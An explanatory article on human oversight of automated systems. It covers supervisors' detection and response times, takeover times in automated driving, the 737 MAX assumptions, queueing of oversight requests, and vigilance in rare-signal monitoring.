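# Human Oversight of Automated Systems and the Hazards of Reacting Without Adequate Information

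## What a human supervisor does and how it fails

A human supervisor watches an automated system at work and has the power to approve, correct or stop what it does. Pilots supervise autopilots, and caseworkers supervise software that sorts benefit claims. The arrangement is old, but legislators now rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this duty as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Supervisors fail either by responding too late or by acting too soon on a mistaken understanding of what is happening.

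### The five steps of the job

In an invented water plant, an automatic doser adds chlorine to the water, and one supervisor looks after it on each shift. One night the doser begins to add too little. The supervisor first has to notice the change, most likely from a falling chlorine reading. Finding the cause is harder, because a failing pump and a dirty sensor can produce the same low reading, but only a failing pump makes the water unsafe. The supervisor then decides what to do, does it (closes the outlet valve, say), and checks whether it worked, since valves sometimes stick.

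Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention feed into the next round of monitoring. In their example, a radiologist spots a wrong output from a diagnostic program, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. They do not count the final check as a separate step, but it should be one, because a supervisor who skips it cannot tell whether the intervention worked.

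A supervisor can fail at any step, and doing the other steps well does not make up for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a case from Poland, where the public employment service used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override the software, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser who noticed a wrong classification and understood why it was wrong might still have been unable to correct it.

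The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, takes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The supervisor needs a technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button gives an adviser the means to intervene, but not the freedom to override the system if the adviser expects trouble from a manager for pressing it.

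### Approving, watching and taking over

Designers can place the supervisor in the sequence of events in three ways. A supervisor is in the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then authorises each stage of the attack. DiNapoli (2026) reports in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase also appears in official US policy, which bars executive agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

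A supervisor is on the loop when the system acts unless a person stops it. This differs from approval in advance in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An inattentive supervisor delays the doser in the water plant if it needs approval before each change, but lets a fault continue if the doser adjusts itself and the supervisor can only close the valve.

Requiring approval in advance is not always safer, because a supervisor may approve an output without properly assessing it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

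In the remaining arrangement, takeover on request, the automation runs by itself until it reaches some limit and then passes control to a person. Of all the arrangements, this one gives the supervisor the least to do from hour to hour but the most at the moment of the request. It also requires the system to detect its own limit. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a common false assumption about automation. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand over control.

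Different fields use these terms differently. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, classify a driver as in, on or out of the loop by physical control of the car and degree of monitoring. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "on the loop" more narrowly, for people who are not expected to step in before an error occurs but may switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. The wider sense, in which the supervisor may stop an action before it does harm, is more useful for asking whether a person can respond in time.

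### Situation awareness and its loss

In all three arrangements the supervisor needs an accurate and current picture of the system, usually called situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies quote from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a drop in the chlorine reading. The second is comprehending what it means, in this case that the doser is failing. The third is projecting what will happen next, which is that unsafe water will reach people's taps. A supervisor can succeed at one level and fail at the next. They may see the reading but take it for a sensor fault, or recognise that the doser is failing but misjudge how soon it will matter.

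Fair evidence suggests that the concept of situation awareness describes something real. A 2021 review by Endsley found 47 studies, from a variety of domains, in which situation awareness predicted performance. The National Academies don't report how many studies found no such link, so the figure is evidence that the link is widespread but is weak evidence of its strength.

A supervisor is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the system, or lost practice in running it, because it runs without them. Merat and colleagues note that researchers on automated driving have not agreed on a definition, perhaps partly because the phrase covers both losses. Experimenters can measure the first loss, and a good display or a short briefing may quickly repair it, but a lost skill comes back only with practice.

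### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of how supervisors get into this state. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers may regard people as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, leaving them only the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching for failures of the automation and taking over when one occurs.

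Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they make few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now perform like an inexperienced one. A clumsy operator also cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction. Because a takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong, it requires more skill than ordinary running does.

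Knowledge also deteriorates without practice. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand. Later generations of supervisors would not have that experience.

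A supervisor also needs to know the current state of the process. People who ran plants manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has just been called to the panel by an alarm has not had that time. Bainbridge reasoned that if they must act quickly, they can do so only on minimum information.

Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. The old remedy of making them keep a log fails because they "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Even an attentive supervisor cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, since it processes more factors, and faster, than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human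 judgement was not good enough for the job, the supervisor has no clear standard to judge by and has been given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of working plants, not on an experiment of her own. The half-hour before the shift is an observation about practice, and she did not measure how long a takeover needs. She also said the problem shrinks when alarms are frequent, because supervisors stay in practice, and when shutting down is simple and cheap, because the designer can automate the shutdown without relying on a person.

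Automation may still reduce total harm if it fails rarely enough, even though people handle the remaining failures badly. But I think a designer cannot assume that the supervisor is as good a backup as the person who used to run the plant by hand, and that assumption becomes less justified as the automation becomes more reliable. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

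People still assume that human supervisors will catch a system's errors. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes recommended unsafe ones. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, its providers had relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations.

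### Late and hasty responses

A late response is a needed intervention that comes after the harm can no longer be prevented, or never comes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver responsible for overseeing it was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time. They also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to ensure she was supervising the car.

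A response is hasty when someone intervenes on wrong or incomplete information despite having time to improve it. If the supervisor of the water plant closes the valve after a single low reading, with ample time to test a sample by hand, the response is hasty even if the doser turns out to have failed, because the good result was luck. A supervisor who closes the valve on a false reading with no time to check it has made an error, but not a hasty one.

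A supervisor who is out of the loop needs time to work out what is happening, and may then intervene too late. Acting sooner means relying on whatever happens to be on the screen.

### Why urging people to be quicker or more careful does not help much

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, helps sort these errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. At any moment a fault is either present or absent, and the supervisor either intervenes or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

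| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No fault** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A late response counts as a miss because it did not prevent the harm. A hasty response often shows up as a false alarm, but it counts as a hit if it happens to be correct. An organisation that looks only at outcomes will therefore overlook some hasty responses.

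How often each outcome occurs depends on two separate things, the supervisor's sensitivity and response threshold. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor tells faults from normal operation. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a supervisor with zero sensitivity cannot distinguish the two, and so intervenes as often in normal hours as in faulty ones. The response threshold is how much evidence the supervisor needs before reacting. Two supervisors may be equally sensitive, but one acts on a faint suspicion while the other waits until hardly any doubt remains.

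In the water plant, the chlorine reading wobbles during ordinary hours and sinks only slightly early in a fault, so a small dip could mean either. Suppose that after a missed fault, management tells the supervisors to react faster. They start closing the valve at smaller dips, which catches faults they would have missed before but also cuts off the supply on nights when nothing is wrong. After several needless stops, management asks for more care, the supervisors wait for deeper dips, and they miss faults again. The instructions changed how far the reading had to fall before the supervisors acted, without making them any better at telling a failing doser from an ordinary wobble.

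Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how the best threshold depends on how common the fault is, how sensitive the detector is, and how good or bad each outcome is. A plant where misses are far worse than needless stops may be better off with supervisors who intervene more readily. Asking for more effort may also raise sensitivity if the supervisor was not paying attention, since lapses of attention and motivation make people overlook cues, as Gaube and colleagues note. If the supervisor is already attentive and has the same evidence as before, asking for speed or caution mainly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

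Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two imaginary forensic analysts who search thousands of digital files for suspects, each with a different kind of AI aid. Such analysts may perform equally well overall even though the aids lead them to weigh evidence differently and make different errors. A single accuracy score does not show whether those errors are overlooked suspects or innocent people under suspicion, a difference that matters a good deal to an investigation.

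The supervisor needs better evidence to reduce both misses and false alarms. A second chlorine sensor would help, because a dirty sensor disturbs only one reading, while a failing pump disturbs both. Waiting also helps, but only if it brings new evidence, such as a deeper dip or the result of a sample test, and a supervisor who waits too long for certainty responds late. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary on military AI, applies similar reasoning to weapons. It argues that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably override its individual decisions, and it recommends that people watch for signs of a wider breakdown, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements.

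How much time a supervisor has and how much evidence is worth waiting for depend on the system. For the invented plant, we assume the following.

| Feature of the invented water plant | Value |
|---|---|
| Unsafe water reaches the taps | 30 minutes after a dosing fault begins |
| The alarm sounds | 10 minutes after the fault begins |
| Closing the valve takes effect | 4 minutes after the supervisor closes it |
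| Dosing faults occur | in 1 of every 1,000 hours |
| Cost of a needless stop | 50 units |
| Cost of unsafe water at the taps | 1,000 units |

The frequency of faults is the base rate, meaning how likely a fault is before anyone considers an alarm or other evidence. The costs are in arbitrary units, so only their relative sizes matter.

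## Working out whether a person can respond in time

A designer can estimate, before a system goes into service, whether its supervisor will have enough time to prevent harm. The first step is to work out the time margin, here with the figures for the water plant:

time margin = time to harm − detection time − time the action needs to work

time margin = 30 − 10 − 4 = 16 minutes

In those 16 minutes the supervisor has to reach the panel, find the cause, decide, and close the valve.

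All three inputs are estimates, and a designer who uses typical values will overestimate the margin on worse nights. If demand for water is high, unsafe water might reach the taps in 25 minutes. A slow fault might not set off the alarm for 14 minutes, and a stiff valve might need 5, which would leave a margin of 6. These three conditions may rarely coincide, so designing for a 6-minute margin could be too pessimistic, but the designer should at least know whether they share a cause.

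The designer then needs to know how often people take longer than the margin, which their average response time doesn't show. Suppose the plant's supervisors take 8 minutes on average to deal with a dosing alarm, half the 16-minute margin, but take more than 16 minutes one time in seven. At one fault per 1,000 hours, the plant has about nine faults a year, so unsafe water would reach the taps about once a year. How often late responses are acceptable depends on the harm they would cause.

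The margin also needs recalculating when the system changes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that AI agents which delegate work to one another leave less time between a failure and its consequences and increase the supervisor's workload. They reason from the properties of such systems and did not measure response times. If they are right, a margin that was adequate for the older software may be too short for its replacement.

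### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured human response times most thoroughly in automated driving. In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then signals the participant to take over, and the experimenters measure how long the participant takes to steer or brake.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

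To find out what makes takeovers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, rather than not | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at a hands-free task, rather than having no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
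| Second takeover, rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request with sound, rather than visual only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less secure than the others.

Drivers are slower to take control when they have more time, apparently because they check the mirrors and settle into position first. A short takeover time in an emergency therefore shows how fast people can act when they must, but it is poor evidence of how long they need to act well. A designer who gives drivers more time should also expect them to use some of it.

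The effect of practice suggests that many published takeover times are too short for real use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and people are about a second faster at their second takeover. A driver who has been asked to take over once in six months is closer to a first-time participant. Some experiments also left out people who never responded, which makes the averages too low, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

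Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody, so drivers might respond faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. That is less than half the average in the simulator studies. But manufacturers' test drivers probably watch the road more closely than an owner reading the news, so the shorter time is not a safe guide for ordinary drivers.

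### The slow drivers

A few very slow drivers can make an automated car dangerous even if most drivers respond quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, complained that designers of control transitions had come to rely on means and medians. They had 26 drivers hand over and resume control in non-urgent situations, such as a planned motorway exit, while either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. The newspaper readers took longer and differed more from one another. Times overall were substantially longer than in earlier publications, which mostly dealt with emergencies. The University of Southampton's announcement of the results, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), concluded that designers should look at the whole range of times.

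Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when their mean is longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A condition that slows the typical driver by a second will therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers by more than a second.

Some drivers can take much longer than average to respond. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading needed an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually bunch at the short end and trail off slowly at the long end. If these times follow a log-normal curve, which is often used to describe that shape, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds, the time many experiments allow, and about one in 100 would need more than 10.

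Even this calculation leaves out the worst cases. A driver who has fallen asleep does not fit the same distribution of response times as one who is reading, and a sample of 20 or 30 alert volunteers will not include a sleeping driver. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their data cannot establish how much time is safe. A designer can use such data to reject a time allowance as too short, but needs another safeguard for when the driver does not respond.

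### Hands on the wheel and understanding the road

In a takeover, taking hold of the wheel is easier than beginning to control the car consciously. Liang and colleagues distinguish between the moment a driver is physically ready to drive and the moment conscious control begins. In the experiments they reviewed, the time to physical readiness changed little between situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex, while the time to conscious control varied a good deal.

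Conscious control is harder to observe, so researchers generally infer it from the first steering movement of more than 2 degrees, or from the driver pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. A frightened driver can do either without understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues call it "rush control" when time runs out while the driver is still working out what is happening.

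Zhang and colleagues also note that several experiments found quick but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a lot on their minds. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign that the situation was dangerous, and a designer who aims only to reduce the average takeover time could encourage drivers to swerve before they look.

Researchers recommend giving drivers much more time to take over than drivers take to make their first movement. Liang and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment in which drivers were given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. The average takeover took about 2 to 3.5 seconds in every condition, yet the experimenters recommended allowing 15. Across the experiments in the same summary, the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The widely used allowance of 7 seconds goes back to a 2013 experiment in which drivers still had low situation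 awareness at that point.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. One study that asked older people about their experience found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another that also considered efficiency found 10 acceptable. A longer allowance can also be worse, because drivers who get a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car adjust the allowance to the driver and the situation, so that the "takeover buffer", the time left once the driver has taken control, is small but positive. That seems reasonable for traffic flow and comfort, but the car must predict how long the driver will take, and an underestimate would shrink the buffer or eliminate it.

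### The ten-second rule for automated cars

Regulators have to choose a response time despite this uncertainty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When such a system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts bringing itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

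The ten-second rule is defensible because the car has to keep driving during the request and then stop by itself. A driver who takes 12 seconds therefore finds the car slowing down under its own control. If the car gave up control after ten seconds, the allowance would be too short, because by the calculation above, one in 100 of the older readers would not yet have touched the controls.

This protection requires a long stretch of road. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for such a stop, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must therefore request a takeover at least 520 metres ahead to stop in time, unless the car slows down while waiting for a response. For an unexpected event, the system must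 request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, when less than 520 metres may be left. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself.

The regulation also partly addresses drivers who take the wheel before they understand the situation. Taking hold of the wheel after a request switches the system off only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. To do this, it may check whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. This excludes a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and has not yet worked out what is happening, because a camera can't measure what the driver has understood. The driver can also override the system by steering hard enough.

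GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a proposal to exempt cars from the ten-second rule if their lane-keeping system already has approval under a broader UN regulation on automated driving. The exemption will take effect if countries adopt the proposal.

### Diagnosis in a nuclear control room

Unlike a driver, who can usually see the hazard after looking up, a plant supervisor has to infer a hidden fault from instruments, and the relevant times are minutes rather than seconds. The best-known estimates come from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It includes a curve showing the probability that a control-room team has still not diagnosed an abnormal event at a given time after the first clear signal.

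| Time since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

For the water plant's 16-minute margin, the curve gives about a 1 in 40 chance of failing to diagnose a fault in time. With nine faults a year, the plant would then miss the deadline about once every four and a half years. This chance is lower than the 1 in 7 assumed earlier, partly because the curve describes a trained team and covers only diagnosis, whereas the plant has one supervisor who must also decide and act.

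The exact figure is only a rough estimate. Swain and Guttmann relied mainly on expert judgement because there were far too few real emergencies in which to time crews, and they gave an uncertainty factor of 10 in either direction for this part of the curve. The true probability at 16 minutes might therefore be 1 in 400 or 1 in 4. For the water plant, those probabilities would mean one late diagnosis in 46 years or two every year. The handbook also has a more pessimistic curve for a first rough analysis, which gives about 1 in 5 at 16 minutes.

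The general pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. Almost nobody has a reliable diagnosis in the first few minutes, but between 10 and 30 minutes, each additional 10 minutes makes one much more likely. A designer therefore gains far more by extending the available time from 10 minutes to 20 than from 60 to 70.

Nuclear engineers often avoid this uncertainty by not relying on human action in their safety analyses for an initial period after an accident begins. Automatic systems have to keep the plant safe on their own until that period ends. Its length differs between countries and types of event, but 30 minutes is a common choice for actions in the control room. Staff may still act sooner if they know what to do, but designers cannot count on them doing so.

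Under a 30-minute convention, the water plant would need an automatic response to a dosing fault, because unsafe water reaches the taps 20 minutes after the alarm. Critics can fairly object that the convention is too strict for a plant with one doser and one valve, where faults are much easier to diagnose than in a reactor. The objection would be stronger if the designer had timed supervisors during realistic faults and even the slowest had needed far less than 16 minutes.

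### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when designers measure response times under the wrong conditions. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

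In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it promptly with the ordinary controls. According to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an internal Boeing document recorded a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds in the simulator and noted that a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic. The designers had this information but went ahead assuming that crews would respond as expected.

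In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the simulator tests Boeing had used to check its assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had made the tail move without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement in flight, so the test pilots faced only one problem. The pilots on the accident flights also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, along with warnings about unreliable airspeed and altitude, and had to work out which of these mattered. The NTSB found that these pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and recommended that manufacturers take account of all the alerts and indications that a failure would set off.

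A person's response time depends on the whole situation in which it is measured. At the water plant, a drill with only a low-chlorine alarm would underestimate the supervisor's response time if a real pump failure also sets off alarms for pressure, flow and power. The designer would have to reproduce all of these alarms in the drill without telling the supervisor which fault to expect.

### How many systems one person can supervise

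So far we have assumed that the supervisor can respond at once. A supervisor who oversees several systems may be busy with another one when the alarm sounds, and the wait uses up part of the same 16 minutes.

Researchers who study how people control groups of robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a simple formula for how many one person can handle. They call the number the fan-out:

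fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it before leaving it alone again. If a doser can run for 24 minutes unattended and each check takes 8 minutes, the supervisor can check three other dosers while the first one runs. The fan-out, or the number of dosers one person can supervise, is therefore 24 ÷ 8 + 1 = 4.

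A designer should not use the formula's result as a staffing plan, because it is an upper limit. A supervisor with four dosers is busy every minute of the shift, so if one check takes 12 minutes instead of 8, every later check starts late. The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to recall the state of a system after working on another, unless the designer counts that as interaction time. Later versions, such as those by Mary Cummings and colleagues, add the time that robots spend waiting for attention, which lowers the limit.

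Neglect time is also hard to define for a system that rarely fails. A doser may run for 1,000 hours without needing anyone, which would give a very large fan-out, and then need someone within 16 minutes. For such systems, the designer has to estimate how long a request for help will wait.

### How long a request waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an answer. Suppose that one supervisor answers requests from several plants. The requests arrive at random and independently of one another, the supervisor takes them in order, and each needs 8 minutes on average, some much less and some much more. The mean wait before the supervisor starts on a request is then

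mean wait = mean handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of time the supervisor spends on requests. Three requests an hour take 24 minutes, so the busy share is 0.4 and the mean wait is 8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 5 minutes. Six requests an hour take 48 minutes. The busy share is now 0.8, and the mean wait is 8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 32 minutes.

| | 3 requests an hour | 6 requests an hour |
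|---|---|---|
| Share of time busy | 40% | 80% |
| Mean wait before the supervisor starts | 5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Requests not finished within 16 minutes | 30% | 67% |

The workload doubles, but the wait becomes six times as long. Two thirds of requests would then miss a 16-minute deadline, even though the supervisor is free for 12 minutes in every hour, which a manager might mistake for spare capacity. At three requests an hour, the mean wait is only 5 minutes, but 30% would still miss the deadline. About 14% would miss it even if the supervisor were always free when a request arrived.

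These results depend on the assumptions. If every request took exactly 8 minutes, the mean waits would be half as long, so making the work more uniform helps even if the average time per request stays the same. Letting urgent alarms go first also helps. At six requests an hour, a rare dosing alarm that moves to the front of the queue would wait only for the request in progress, which is about 6 minutes on average instead of 32. But this works only if the system can identify urgent requests, and the supervisor still has to switch from one problem to another. The same arithmetic applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents, who can receive many more requests.

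### When many requests come at once

The assumption that requests arrive independently is the one most likely to fail in an emergency. A supervisor who averages three requests an hour, each taking 8 minutes, can handle them without delay if they arrive 20 minutes apart. If all three arrive together, the third waits 16 minutes before the supervisor looks at it, which uses up the time margin in the water plant.

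A large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led to a backlog of requests to the remote staff who assist Waymo's driverless taxis. According to the company's account, published a few days later, its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and because so many lights were out at once, the requests came in a burst. Some cars waited for an answer, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

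Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. On an ordinary day, a request for confirmation causes little delay because dark traffic signals are rare and staff are free to answer. The power cut darkened signals across the city at the same time, and checks that were sensible for a single car obstructed the fleet. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively and, in effect, ask people less often.

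An average over ordinary days would not have revealed the problem, so a designer has to look for events that could trigger many requests at once, such as a power cut, a storm, a faulty software update, or a bad batch of chemicals delivered to every plant in a region. The designer then has to work out how long the last request in the burst will wait and what the system will do in the meantime. A car that stops while it waits may block a fire engine, and a doser that keeps running may send out unsafe water.

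### What to do when the margin is too small

If the slowest responses take longer than the margin allows, the designer can automate the first response. The automated car does this by stopping when its driver does not answer, and the water plant could close its own valve. The supervisor would then have time to investigate while the supply is safe. The drawback is needless stops when the automation is wrong, at 50 units each in the plant, so the choice of response matters as much as its speed.

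Another option is to slow the process. A storage tank that delays the water by 10 minutes between the doser and the taps would raise the margin from 16 minutes to 26. On the nuclear handbook's curve, this lowers the chance of a late diagnosis from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 400. For the hypothetical supervisors at the start of this section, whose times vary more, it lowers the share of late responses only from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 26. The benefit depends on how slow the slowest people are, which is a reason to measure their response times before paying for the tank. For a car, the equivalent is a lower speed, which gives the driver more time for the same length of visible road.

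The designer can also give each supervisor fewer systems, or add people. Suppose a second supervisor joins the one who receives six requests an hour. If each takes half of the plants, the mean wait falls from 32 minutes to about 5. If both answer requests from a common queue, it falls to about a minute and a half, because neither sits idle while a request waits for the other. But sharing a queue requires both to know all the plants, and a supervisor who has to know twice as many plants may take longer to understand each one.

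Adding staff or giving each supervisor fewer systems can only remove the time spent waiting for a supervisor to become free. In the water plant, a supervisor with nothing else to do would still miss the 16-minute deadline one time in seven. To reduce those misses, the designer would have to lengthen the margin or make the valve close automatically.

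## Helping a person notice rare failures

The time margin helps only if the supervisor notices the fault. In the water plant, an alarm should sound 10 minutes after the doser fails, but alarms can fail too, and then the supervisor has to spot the falling chlorine reading unaided. People miss such signals because their attention declines over a long watch, because they overlook things that rarely appear, and because they check a machine less once it has proved reliable. Investigators may describe all of these as inattention in an accident report, but each cause needs a different remedy. For instance, a rest break can restore attention, but it does not make people more likely to expect a fault.

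### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines from aircraft missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had strong reasons to try. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the deliberately dull task that the psychologist Norman Mackworth used to study the problem. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. The observers only had to report the skips.

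In Mackworth's 1948 paper, 25 observers detected about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, 74% in the second and 72% in the last. Later experiments confirmed that detection declines early. At least half of the decline typically occurs within 15 minutes, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and concluded that the decline is small for signals that do not move and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines for moving signals to tired eyes.

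A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another of Mackworth's conditions, the observers also had to listen for a telephone, and after an hour a caller urged them to try harder. Detections rose sharply, but it is unclear whether the encouragement or the interruption was responsible. Telling observers that an aircraft was entering a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, made no difference.

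Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people watch for rare signals over a long period. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute through 75 years of experiments. Reviewers in the 1970s concluded that observers mainly raise their threshold for reporting a signal as time passes. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a fairly large average drop in sensitivity as well. Observers may also stop looking for a while. This lowers both hits and false alarms and is difficult to distinguish in the data from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. The cause matters to designers because feedback on missed signals might correct a raised threshold, but it cannot help someone who is looking away when the signal appears.

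Mackworth's results probably exaggerate the problem for the water plant. A skipped step is over in a second, but a low chlorine reading stays on the screen until someone acts. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline over a watch when the signal persists. A supervisor whose attention has drifted would still see the low reading eventually, but might lose several minutes of the time margin. Keeping the abnormal reading on the display is therefore an easy improvement where a fault appears only briefly.

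### Targets that rarely appear

People also miss rare things when they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a task similar to baggage screening. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

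People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that they inspect less of the image and may never look at the target. Habit can also cause misses, because someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row may press the same button again before registering the target. People caught many of these mistakes in experiments that let them take back their last answer. The same habit could lead someone who approves an AI agent's commands all day to approve a dangerous one without checking it.

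Experts also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in ordinary work, according to the summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The images were the same, so rarity is the likely explanation, although the radiologists may also have read more carefully because the session was plainly a test.

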